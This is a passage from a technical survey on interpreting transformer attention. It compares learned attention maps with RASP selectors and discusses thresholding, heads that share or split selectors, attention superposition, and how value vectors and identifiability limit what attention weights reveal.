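The brackets replace negative numbers with zero, and the function chooses the threshold $\tau$ for each row so that the weights sum to one. A single key gets all the attention once its lead reaches $1/(\alpha-1)$. For $\alpha=2$ this is a lead of 1, whether there are 50 keys or 5,000. However, a fixed $\alpha$ may exclude too many keys when many are relevant, so Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn how to scale its scores with input length. Trained on 64 tokens, their model was 95.3% accurate at recalling associated items in inputs of about 65,000 tokens.

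Another approach is to limit which keys can receive attention before applying softmax. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes systems that divide the context into blocks, choose the relevant ones, and attend only within those. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over a fixed number of top-scoring keys does not disperse. For such models, the predicted map needs to exclude the same keys before each row is normalized, as it does for a causal mask.

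Post-normalization acts on a head's output instead of its attention weights. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model must give equal probability to every token missing from the input. A simple solution attends uniformly, as a selector that picks every position would. However, each token contributes only $1/n$ of the output, so the margin between missing and present tokens shrinks as the input gets longer, even when the attention map matches the selector perfectly. Rescaling the attention layer's output to a standard size can restore the margin, and this improved performance on longer inputs in the paper's experiments.

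### Replacing soft attention in a bracket model

One way to find out whether softness matters is to remove it from a trained model and compare the results. Friedman and colleagues did this in the experiments on nested brackets mentioned earlier. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then measured how well the models predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

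The first layer attended broadly and seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second attended to the most recent opening bracket that was still unmatched. This rule needs unique-hard attention. In "[](", for example, both opening brackets are at depth 1, but only the round one is still open. Average-hard attention would split its weight between them, whereas unique-hard attention can correctly select the rightmost one.

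Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

| Simplification | Method | Agreement with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| low-rank projection | keep only the main directions of variation in the keys and queries | close on familiar structures, worse on new structures and depths |
| clustering | replace each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones | close on familiar structures, worse on new structures and depths |
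| one-hot attention | give all the weight to the highest-scoring key | close everywhere except at new depths |

The projections and clusters were derived from 1,000 training strings. The errors suggest why four dimensions were enough for familiar structures but too few for new ones. There is always an even number of brackets between two matching ones, and when the simplified models chose a wrong position, it was usually an even number of places from the right one. The projection had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer differences. In RASP terms, the simplified models followed a coarser selector that happened to work for the strings in the sample.

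One-hot attention does not depend on a sample of training data, and it performed better. At new depths, its outputs differed from the original model's because it was slightly more accurate, especially where the original model already gave the right bracket the most attention. The original model made some of its errors because it gave too much weight to other positions. A hard selector would therefore correctly describe which bracket the second layer chooses in these cases, but it would overstate the model's accuracy on deep nesting.

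The models were tiny, so Friedman and colleagues also projected the keys and queries of larger models trained to complete Java code, one head at a time. Simplifying a head that resembled an induction head did the most damage. When the next character belonged to a word that had occurred before, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in other programming languages. Friedman and colleagues did not test one-hot attention in these larger models.

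### Imprecision or information

Soft attention weights can be an imperfect version of a hard choice, or the differences between them can carry information that the model uses. Sharpening the attention should have different effects in these two cases. If the softness is imprecision, sharpening should leave the answers unchanged or improve them, as one-hot attention did for the bracket models. Mohsenvand gives a clear example from the card game SET, where the task is to recognize whether two cards on the table complete a set with a third. Networks trained with 8 cards on the table were 72.0% accurate with 364 cards. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%.

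In the sorting model described in the previous section, by contrast, the graded scores contain the rule, because they rank the candidates for the next number. A graded selector can also give some tokens more weight than others. If a head scores every "a" at $\ln 2$ and every "b" at 0, each "a" counts twice as much as each "b" in the average. No single yes-or-no selector over these tokens predicts that attention map, but a program can count the two letters separately and double the count of "a". Huang and colleagues prove more generally that programs in their softmax dialect that ignore position, round their results and use only scores of this kind can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a variant based on counting. Graded attention in one head may therefore correspond to several all-or-nothing counts.

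Evidence that a head spreads its attention for a reason does not always favour graded weights over a selector. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments. One task was majority, deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. The three theories that model attention as hard selection of a limited number of positions predicted that transformers would find it difficult. Small transformers learned it anyway, and models trained on lengths of 8 to 32 still succeeded at length 256. (Five pretrained language models, answering without reasoning, did not solve it at length 128.)

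The result is evidence against unique-hard attention as a general model of transformers, because a head that attends to only one token cannot determine which symbol is more common. The result is still consistent with RASP, because under average-hard attention a selector that picks every position gives the proportion of 1s, which the program can compare with 1/2. Merrill and colleagues had already shown that saturated attention can solve majority.

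Altabaa and colleagues also tested C-RASP, which can average but cannot choose positions by comparing a query with a key. It wrongly predicted that a simple induction task would be difficult. They conclude that a good model of attention should be soft and dependent on content. RASP's selectors meet these requirements in a limited sense, since they compare queries with keys and average over everything they select, but they cannot give some selected positions more weight than others.

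The majority task also shows that how the attention map is sharpened matters. If a head attends uniformly to find a proportion, one-hot attention would make its output wrong, even though the original map matched a selector perfectly. The comparison should use the same kind of hard attention as the candidate program.

### Turning a map into a selector

Researchers sometimes work in the opposite direction and turn a learned map into a selector by treating every weight above a cut-off as true and the rest as false. This makes the two objects easy to compare, but the cut-off can create the match. The learned row used earlier to illustrate the agreement scores was (0.1, 0.6, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05). It produces four different selectors:

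| Cut-off | Selected keys |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.07 | 0, 1 and 3 |
| 0.01 | all five |

A program that predicts keys 1 and 3 matches this row perfectly at a cut-off of 0.15, and a rival that predicts only key 1 matches it perfectly at 0.3. Before thresholding, the two programs had intersection-over-union scores of 0.54 and 0.43, respectively. Choosing the cut-off that gives the best match is another way of searching through candidates, so it needs the same precautions.

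No fixed cut-off suits every length or every selector. With a cut-off of 0.5, the head with a lead of 5 follows its selector at length 50 but appears to select nothing at length 500. A head that divides its attention evenly among 20 keys gives each 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 would also leave its rows empty. Veličković and colleagues let the minimum weight depend on the number of items when they define which items contribute to an output.

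A cut-off relative to the largest weight in the row avoids the dependence on length. Keeping every key with at least half the largest weight means keeping every key whose score is within $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ of the highest, and adding keys doesn't change which existing keys are kept unless a new key has a higher score than all of them. However, this method always selects at least one key, and a head with nearly uniform weights will appear to select most or all of them.

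The range of cut-offs that give the same selector shows how much that selector depends on the researcher's choice. For the head with a lead of 5 at length 500, the selected key has a weight of 0.23 and the others have about 0.0015 each. Any cut-off between these values picks out the same key, and the upper end of the range is about 150 times the lower end, so the selector reflects a clear division in the head's scores. In the five-key row, the selector for keys 1 and 3 appears only for cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.2, a factor of two, so it depends heavily on the researcher's choice. With α-entmax, the researcher has less to choose because the model's own threshold determines which keys get zero weight.

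Even a stable cut-off discards the differences among the keys above it. Suppose the sorting head has just written 4 and can attend to 9, 10 and 15. A high cut-off keeps only 9, which suggests the rule "next larger number". A low cut-off keeps all three, which suggests "any larger number". Neither selector records how the head ranks the three numbers.

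## One selector spread over several heads, and one head serving several selectors

Several heads can each apply part of one selector, and one head can apply different selectors to different tokens. Comparing one attention map with one selector assumes that a single head applies the whole selector and does nothing else, so a correct RASP program may not match any individual head well.

### One selector in two heads

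Suppose a program uses `flip` to fetch both the letter and the position number from the opposite end of a string:

```
letter = aggregate(flip, tokens)
place  = aggregate(flip, indices)
```

One head can perform two aggregations that use the same selector if its value-output matrix passes on both pieces of information. Weiss and colleagues note that a compiler can merge such aggregations when they are in the same layer. A trained model may instead use two heads with identical maps, so two heads matching `flip` are not evidence against the program.

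As noted earlier, counting without a BOS token takes a second head to check whether position 0 matches. The program contains only one call to `selector_width` on one selector, but the call expands into two heads with different maps:

```
or0   = same_tok or select(indices, 0, ==)
and0  = same_tok and select(indices, 0, ==)
width = 1 / aggregate(or0, light0) - 1 + aggregate(and0, light0, 0)
```

As before, `light0` is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The final 0 in the last line is the default for rows that select nothing. On "aab", without a causal mask, the two heads work as follows:

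| | map for `or0` | output | map for `and0` | output | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (a)** | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **query 1 (a)** | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **query 2 (b)** | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing selected | 0 | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |

`same_tok` predicts a map with all its weight on position 2 in the row for "b". Neither of the two maps matches this, and neither does their average. The heads contribute different numbers, and the feed-forward network has to combine them.

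### Adding maps together

The heads in a layer add their outputs, so position $i$ receives

$$\sum_h\sum_j a^{(h)}_{ij}\,W^{(h)}_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. If two heads have the same value-output matrix $W$, this becomes

$$\sum_j\big(a^{(1)}_{ij}+a^{(2)}_{ij}\big)\,W x_j$$

If two heads have the same value-output matrix $W$, the pair acts like a single head whose map is the average of the two and whose value-output matrix is $2W$. If their matrices are multiples of each other, $c_1W$ and $c_2W$, the effective weights are $c_1a^{(1)}_{ij}+c_2a^{(2)}_{ij}$. But if one head fetches letters and the other fetches position numbers, no single map describes what the pair does.

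Even when the heads have identical matrices, averaging their attention maps does not always give the map of the combined selector. Suppose one head attends to key 1 and another divides its attention equally between keys 2 and 3. The average of their maps is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but a selector for all three keys gives each a weight of 1/3. If the keys hold the values 6, 0 and 0, the heads' average is 3 and the selector's is 2. Matching the selector requires weighting each head's output in proportion to the number of keys it selects, here 1/3 and 2/3.

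The value-output matrices are fixed, but the number of keys each head selects can change with the input. If the second head selected four keys instead of two, the correct weights would be 1/5 and 4/5. Two heads can therefore reproduce the combined selector on every input only if the ratio between their key counts stays the same, or if later layers have access to the counts and can correct for them.

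This problem does not arise when two heads divide up the queries instead of the keys, with each head attending to BOS for the other's queries. If BOS contributes nothing to the output, the sum of their outputs is exactly right. But the averaged map has half its weight on BOS in every row, so its selected weight is only 0.5. Correcting for the length of the value vectors, as for other attention to BOS, removes this artificial penalty.

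Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, studied how hard it is to learn such a sum from examples of a layer's inputs and outputs. They give evidence that in the worst case the computation required must grow exponentially with the number of heads. It may therefore be hard to tell from a layer's outputs alone what each head contributes, though a researcher who can read the maps and weights is in a much better position.

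### "And" and "or" inside one head

A head can also combine two conditions by adding their scores. Suppose each condition adds 5 to the score of a key that meets it:

| Conditions met | Score | Weight | "And" predicts | "Or" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 0.987 | 1 | 1/3 |
| only A | 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 1/3 |
| only B | 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 1/3 |
| neither | 0 | <0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The sum approximates "and" well as long as some key meets both conditions. If none does, attention goes to the keys that meet only one, although the selector picks nothing. A BOS token with a score of 7.5 would prevent this, since that is higher than the score of any key that meets only one condition and lower than the score of any key that meets both.

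The `and0` head doesn't need BOS. One way to build it gives a matching token a score of 1 and position 0 an extra 1/2, then multiplies all scores by 100 to sharpen the attention. In "aab", position 0 has the highest score for both "a" queries. For the "b" query, the highest score is at "b" itself, where `light0` is 0, because every token matches itself. This head should therefore attend to copies of the current token in rows where `and0` selects nothing.

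"Or" is harder because, as in the earlier example, a key that meets both conditions takes all the weight after sharpening. A BOS token at position 0 prevents this for `or0`. Without it, position 0 in "aab" meets both conditions for each "a" query, so the two heads return a count of 1 instead of 2.

Two heads can still count correctly in one layer by dividing the work differently. One adds the scores for "matches" and "is first", and the other simply applies `same_tok`. Their weights on position 0 are:

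| | added scores | `same_tok` | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (a)** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/(1/2) = 2 |
| **query 1 (a)** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/(1/2) = 2 |
| **query 2 (b)** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/(1/2) − 1 = 1 |

If the `same_tok` head gives position 0 any weight, the feed-forward network takes the reciprocal of that weight. Otherwise the network uses the other head and subtracts 1. Weiss and colleagues don't describe the mismatched maps of their models without BOS, so we don't know whether those models used a pair like this one.

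Giving each condition its own head is another way to approximate "or", but it counts the overlap twice. If A selects keys 1 and 2 and B selects keys 1 and 3, the average map is again (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). A third head that attends to key 1 alone can correct this with a negative weight:

$$\tfrac23\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\big)+\tfrac23\big(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12\big)-\tfrac13(1,0,0)=\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\big)$$

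Like the weights in the earlier example, these depend on how many keys each head selects.

### Summed conditions in language models

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to separate conditions that a head adds together. For each condition, they collect keys that meet it and keys that don't, while keeping other properties fixed, and compute

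$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

where $q$ and $k$ are query and key vectors. The main directions of this matrix show where the head encodes the condition.

In the first experiment, a single head was trained to find the one key out of 16 that matched a query on two hidden variables. Swapping the coordinates for both variables between the right key and another key moved all the attention to the other key. The head kept the two variables separate only if it had enough dimensions for both. Otherwise it compressed them into shared dimensions, and the method no longer recovered how many dimensions each variable had.

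Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B were given prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held one of them. Some heads attended to the right box using both the object's name and its place in the list. The same box meets both conditions in an ordinary prompt, so an attention map can't show which one matters. Swapping the coordinates for either condition moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. A candidate program with only one of these conditions would match the map but be incomplete.

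Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a similar sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", which the model completed with "Sue". Part of the score came from the induction rule, which matched "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary", and part came from a match between features for names of aunts and uncles. The heads also tended to attend to names in general.

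### Comparing a program with a group of heads

The simplest way to compare a whole program with a model is to score every head against every selector and look for the best one-to-one pairing. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves efficiently. Picking the highest score first can give a poor result:

| | selector 1 | selector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **head A** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
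| **head B** | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing head A with selector 1 leaves head B with selector 2, for a total of 1.0. The opposite pairing gives 1.5. Pairings that violate the program's order should be excluded. For example, the head that computes `length` has to come before the one that applies `flip`.

A one-to-one pairing of selectors with heads will be wrong if one head applies two selectors, so each selector's best head without this restriction is also worth recording. If two selectors have the same best head, the researcher can test each selector on the inputs where it should apply.

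For a selector that several heads may share, we can add up their maps with weights that reflect what each head contributes. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another in the next layer. If $v_s$ is the feature at the attended position and $v_t$ the feature it influences, head $h$ contributes in proportion to

$$c_h\,a^{(h)}_{ij},\qquad c_h=v_t^{\top}W^{(h)}_{OV}\,v_s$$

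Adding these terms over the heads and dividing by the sum of the $c_h$ gives an effective map for that piece of information. For example, if head 1 attends only to key 1, head 2 attends equally to keys 2 and 3, and $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$, the effective map gives each key a weight of one third. If some of the $c_h$ are negative, the heads partly cancel and the result may not resemble any selector.

Ablation can show how the heads depend on each other. If they are complementary, like the two heads that count without BOS, removing either can be almost as harmful as removing both. If they duplicate each other's work, removing either may do little harm while removing both does a lot, so testing one head at a time would miss the function they share. To change one of Haiku's completions, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads at once, which they attribute partly to later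 heads compensating.

Searching over groups of heads makes chance matches much more likely. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Fitting the weights $c_h$ to the prediction increases the risk further. For a row with ten keys, ten heads with linearly independent attention weights can reproduce any prediction exactly. The $c_h$ should therefore come from the model's matrices. If the researcher fits them instead, the precautions for choosing the best of many selectors apply here too, and the researcher should combine heads in the same way for the random baselines.

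### Evidence for attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more attention functions than it has heads, by spreading functions over several heads and mixing several functions in each head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that packs five functions into two heads. Each function had its own attention map and value-output matrix, and the model learned to mix the five into two heads. Superposition appeared when the value-output matrices were sparse, but usually not when they were dense. The toy model was given the five maps instead of learning them, and it combined them linearly, so the experiment does not show that softmax heads would learn such mixtures.

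In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement with 100,000 features for an attention layer in a real 18-layer language model. Each feature used its own weighted sum of the original heads' attention maps. When they allowed only one head per feature, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. They describe their results as preliminary and treat this one as moderate evidence for superposition. Part of the difference may arise because weighted sums are more flexible.

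Some features in the unrestricted version attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single selector can't express this, but a program can by subtracting one `aggregate` from another.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, used about 6,000 of these units for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, with 64 active per token. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each unit's output:

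| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| one | about 1/2 |
| two | about 1/4 |
| three | about 1/8 |
| more than three | about 1/8 |

One unit continued repeated phrases only when the next word was "you", and its output came almost equally from two induction heads.

These shares concern outputs, so they don't directly measure whether the units need mixed attention maps. He and colleagues also trained a version limited to the original heads' query and key weights. It left 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% for units that learned their own weights. The small difference suggests that the original maps are adequate for most units, although a function spread over two heads could appear as two separate units in the restricted version.

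Heads can also work together without sharing a selector. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes several heads that estimate how many characters remain before the end of a line. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance, and a single head could not distinguish some distances, so the estimate depends on the combination of heads, as it does in counting without BOS.

### Heads with several functions

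Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that serves several selectors. It attends from the second part of a year to the first, between the pieces of long words, and from each line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. In RASP, this head would be three selectors joined by "or", which rarely compete within a row because they apply to different query tokens. Scoring each selector only on the rows where it applies would reveal the match, whereas averaging over ordinary text would make any one of them seem to describe the head badly.

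A head can also appear to have more functions than it does. Another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Luger and colleagues found no separate clusters for these uses. The head's key weights map different features for relevant content to similar vectors, so the researchers' best guess is that the head applies one general rule.

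Estimates of how many heads serve several functions depend heavily on what counts as a function. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten most prominent features of every head in GPT-2 small. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% have at least two tasks. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used heads' weights to sort them into four broad categories, such as translation and factual knowledge. Of the heads it could classify, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B belonged to more than one category.

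A head with two labels may implement only one selector. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested heads in the language model BERT for several roles independently. Depending on the task, 42% to 89% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as attending to nearby tokens. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a single selector could produce both labels. Testing such a head on sentences where related words are far apart would show which rule it follows.

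### Evidence that single heads do most of the work

Some functions are concentrated in very few heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reports that translation models depend mostly on specialized heads and that the rest can be pruned. Positional heads, whose largest weight falls on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, were among the most important. That weight averaged more than 0.8 in every such head, so a simple RASP selector for the previous or next position describes them well.

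Induction in Pythia-160M is also concentrated in one head. He et al. measured how much each head contributes to it, and the top head scored 4.00 while the next scored 0.89. Yet the unit for "you" relied almost equally on the top head and on one that scored 0.62. One head can therefore contribute the most to a broad function even when some narrower parts of that function are spread over several heads.

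Huang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a program. They reduced the four-layer model for finding the most frequent character to a three-line program. They also trained a one-layer model with four heads on the same task, and shortened its literal translation from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program. Each three-line program contains a single `aggregate`, so the attention of one head was enough in each case.

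However, this kind of pruning favours solutions concentrated in a few heads, because it rewards removing any head that duplicates another. Before pruning, several of the larger model's 16 heads could have collected the same character counts. To test this, one could compare the program's selector with every head in the original model, then ablate the matching heads together.

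## Why a matching map does not show which values are aggregated

Each `aggregate` line specifies both a selector and the values to average, so finding every head that applies the selector checks only half of the line. In the formula for a head, the attention weights $a_{ij}$ do not depend on the value-output matrix $W_{OV}$, so the attention map gives no information about the values. Conversely, changing the query-key matrix changes the attention weights but not the vector $W_{OV}x_j$ at each position.

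In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) changed only the keys in models that process images and text together. They copied the key of a heavily attended text token into eight random image tokens, which then received 91–97% of the attention within the image. Random keys of the same length received at most 9%.

### One selector, three programs

The program for counting with a BOS token uses the selector `or0`, which picks position 0 and every copy of the current token. Other programs can apply the same selector to other values:

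```
count_part = aggregate(or0, light0)
label_part = aggregate(or0, labels)
place_part = aggregate(or0, indices)
```

On "§abab", without a causal mask, each letter's row has a weight of 1/3 on § and on each of the letter's two copies. Suppose that an earlier layer has stored the label 6 at the first "a" and the label 9 at the first "b", with 0 everywhere else. The three lines then give the following results:

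| Values | At positions 0 to 4 | Output at each "a" | Output at each "b" | What a later step can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `light0` | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | number of copies: 2 for both letters |
| `labels` | 0, 6, 9, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | the letter's label: 6 or 9 |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/3 | 2 | average position of the copies: 2 or 3 |

All three programs predict the same map, so they get the same score. To choose between two selectors, a researcher can look for an input on which their predicted maps differ, but no such input exists for these programs. More than one of the programs could also be correct, since one head can perform several aggregations with the same selector.

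### Large weights on short vectors

A map can also mislead about which positions matter to a head's output. Suppose a head gives three keys weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their transformed values $W_{OV}x_j$ have lengths 0.1, 2 and 3. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.08, 0.2 and 0.3. A selector that picks only the first key would have a selected weight of 0.8, although that key contributes the least.

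Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these products in BERT. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put large weights on separator tokens, periods and commas. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found these tokens contributed little because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely cancelled out, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

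Common words had shorter vectors too. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT's values therefore reduce the influence of common words, which the attention maps hardly reflect.

The researchers also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which words correspond. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using the lengths of the weighted vectors.

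Lengths are still an incomplete measure, because vectors can cancel. Suppose that the three weighted vectors in the example lie along one line and that the second points the opposite way. The output is then 0.08 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.18, and the second key makes it smaller. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by projecting each weighted vector onto the total output $o_i$:

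$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\;a_{ij}W_{OV}x_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

These contributions sum to one but can be negative. In the example they are 0.44, −1.11 and 1.67.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in this measure across tokens other than the first. Weight multiplied by the vector's length accounted for 58%, and weight multiplied by the vector's alignment with the output accounted for 83%. The measure is by definition the product of all three factors, so these percentages show how much each factor matters to it, not whether it is a good measure. To test that, Cunningham and Cirone set the values of selected tokens to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. In all four models they tried, their measure identified the important tokens better than attention weights did, whether or not the weights were corrected for length.

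The first token needs separate treatment because it often attracts most of the attention, and the evidence is mixed on whether attending to it has any effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the first token's value vectors are unusually short in five open-weight models, which suggests that it has none. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes setting the first token's value to zero in heads that give it more than 75% of their attention, and concludes that the value carries no useful information there. But when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got steadily worse. They found that this value points slightly against the values of other tokens, so it can cancel part of what a head collects from them. The last two results may be compatible, because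 a head that gives the first token nearly all its attention collects little from other tokens to cancel.

Zhang and colleagues found that heavily attended tokens in models that process images sometimes add little to the attention output and sometimes dominate it. In four models, a few image tokens received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the attention output. When the researchers edited these tokens' keys to move the attention elsewhere, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In the Gemma-4 models, however, the heavily attended image tokens had values of ordinary size and dominated their layers' attention output. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the attention weights alone, and so has to measure the values before concluding that such attention has little effect.

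### A position holds more than its own token

A head that attends to position $j$ may aggregate something other than the token at position $j$. Suppose that a first-layer head has written the preceding letter, `prev_token`, into the residual stream at each position, as in the string-copying program. A second-layer head with the map of `flip` could then aggregate either `tokens` or `prev_token`. On "hey", position 0 attends to position 2 in both cases, but it collects "y" if the head aggregates `tokens` and "e" if it aggregates `prev_token`.

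Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much each vector in BERT mixes information from different input tokens. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector is to every input token, then calculated the share of that sensitivity due to the token at the vector's own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

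Even so, applying a learned linear transformation to the last layer's vectors and then searching among the tokens of the same passage recovered the original token 93% of the time. A vector deep in BERT therefore usually identifies its own token but also depends on many others.

In layers after the first, a candidate program therefore has to specify which earlier step produced the values it aggregates.

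### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also investigated whether a head's output on one input determines its attention weights. A small example illustrates why it may not. Take three positions whose transformed values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2:

| Selected keys | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the middle one | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| the two ends | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |

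Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to a row of weights changes neither its sum nor the output.

Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed values. A row of attention weights $a$ produces the output $aT$, so adding $\tilde a$ to $a$ leaves the output unchanged if $\tilde aT=0$. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the width of the head's value vectors, so this equation has a non-zero solution whenever the input has more than $d_v$ positions. The new weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. With this extra constraint, a non-zero solution is guaranteed if there are more than $d_v+1$ positions. The new weights must also be non-negative, which holds if $\tilde a$ is small enough, because softmax weights are always positive. BERT's heads have a width of 64, so the guarantee begins at 66 tokens.

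Shorter inputs can be ambiguous too. If a head's values encode only tokens, two copies of "a" supply the same vector, so the output does not depend on how the head divides its attention between them. Intersection over union would still penalize an uneven division.

Alternatives usually stay close to the original when one key has nearly all the weight, because the other weights can't fall below zero. In the example, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) allows only tiny changes. The exception is when the middle key has nearly all the weight, since that weight can move to the two ends. The result therefore matters most for selectors that average over many keys.

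A researcher can read the attention map directly from the model, but several different maps can give the same output on a given input. Some differences between the learned map and the predicted one may therefore not affect the output, and some of the features that match may not affect it either.

One response is to discard the part of the map that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues subtract from each row its component in the null space, the set of all $\tilde a$ with $\tilde aT=0$, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on separator tokens. Sun and Marasović (2021) also found that effective attention is less associated with separators, in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. In the example, all three rows have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4), which does not sum to one, so it is hard to compare with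 a predicted map.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) changes the projection so that each row still sums to one. The paper argues that the result is always a probability distribution, but this is incorrect because entries can be negative. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes approximately (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The projection also turns all three rows in the table into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so a head that attends only to the middle key would appear to select everything. Projected weights are useful for checking whether two maps have the same effect, but not for identifying the selector.

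Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that an alternative map counts only if some queries and keys can produce it. The rank of a head's score matrix cannot exceed the width of its keys, but an arbitrary map may require scores of higher rank. They trained a one-layer model to classify film reviews, then constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative required scores of rank higher than 64, the width of the head's keys. However, they generated the alternatives at random, so the test does not rule out an alternative that the head could produce.

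Considering more inputs also reduces the ambiguity. If the middle value in the example changes from 1 to 5, the three rows give 5, 1 and 7/3. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies stacks of attention layers with one head each, no causal mask and no feed-forward networks. It proves that, except in special cases, the complete input-output function determines every layer's attention scores and the combined effect of all the value matrices. One exception is when a layer makes all positions identical, because later attention maps then have no effect on the output. Recovering the scores in practice may be very hard. If we use only derivatives of the function at the zero input, a fourth layer's scores have no effect below order 55.

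*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) covers the case where the outputs of several heads are summed. The input-output function is enough to distinguish heads with different query-key matrices. But heads with the same query-key matrix always have identical maps, and their value matrices add together, so the function is the same whether two aggregations under one selector take place in one head or in two.

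Training may also favour some solutions over others that would work equally well. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a task that a model could solve with either sparse or overlapping attention patterns, and reports that training consistently led to the sparse ones.

### Testing what a head collects

A researcher who has the model's weights can examine the value-output matrix directly. Let $U$ be the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream vector into a score for each possible next token. With $E$ as the matrix of token embeddings, the table

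$$U\,W_{OV}\,E$$

has a column for each attended token and a row for each output token. An entry states how much full attention to the column's token raises the score of the row's token, apart from the effects of layer normalization. High entries on the diagonal mean that the head copies tokens. Replacing $E$ with the position embeddings $P$ gives the corresponding table for positions. Huang and colleagues use products of this kind for the output lines of their programs. If a head fetches letters for `reverse`, the token table should have a strong diagonal, and the columns of the position table should hardly differ.

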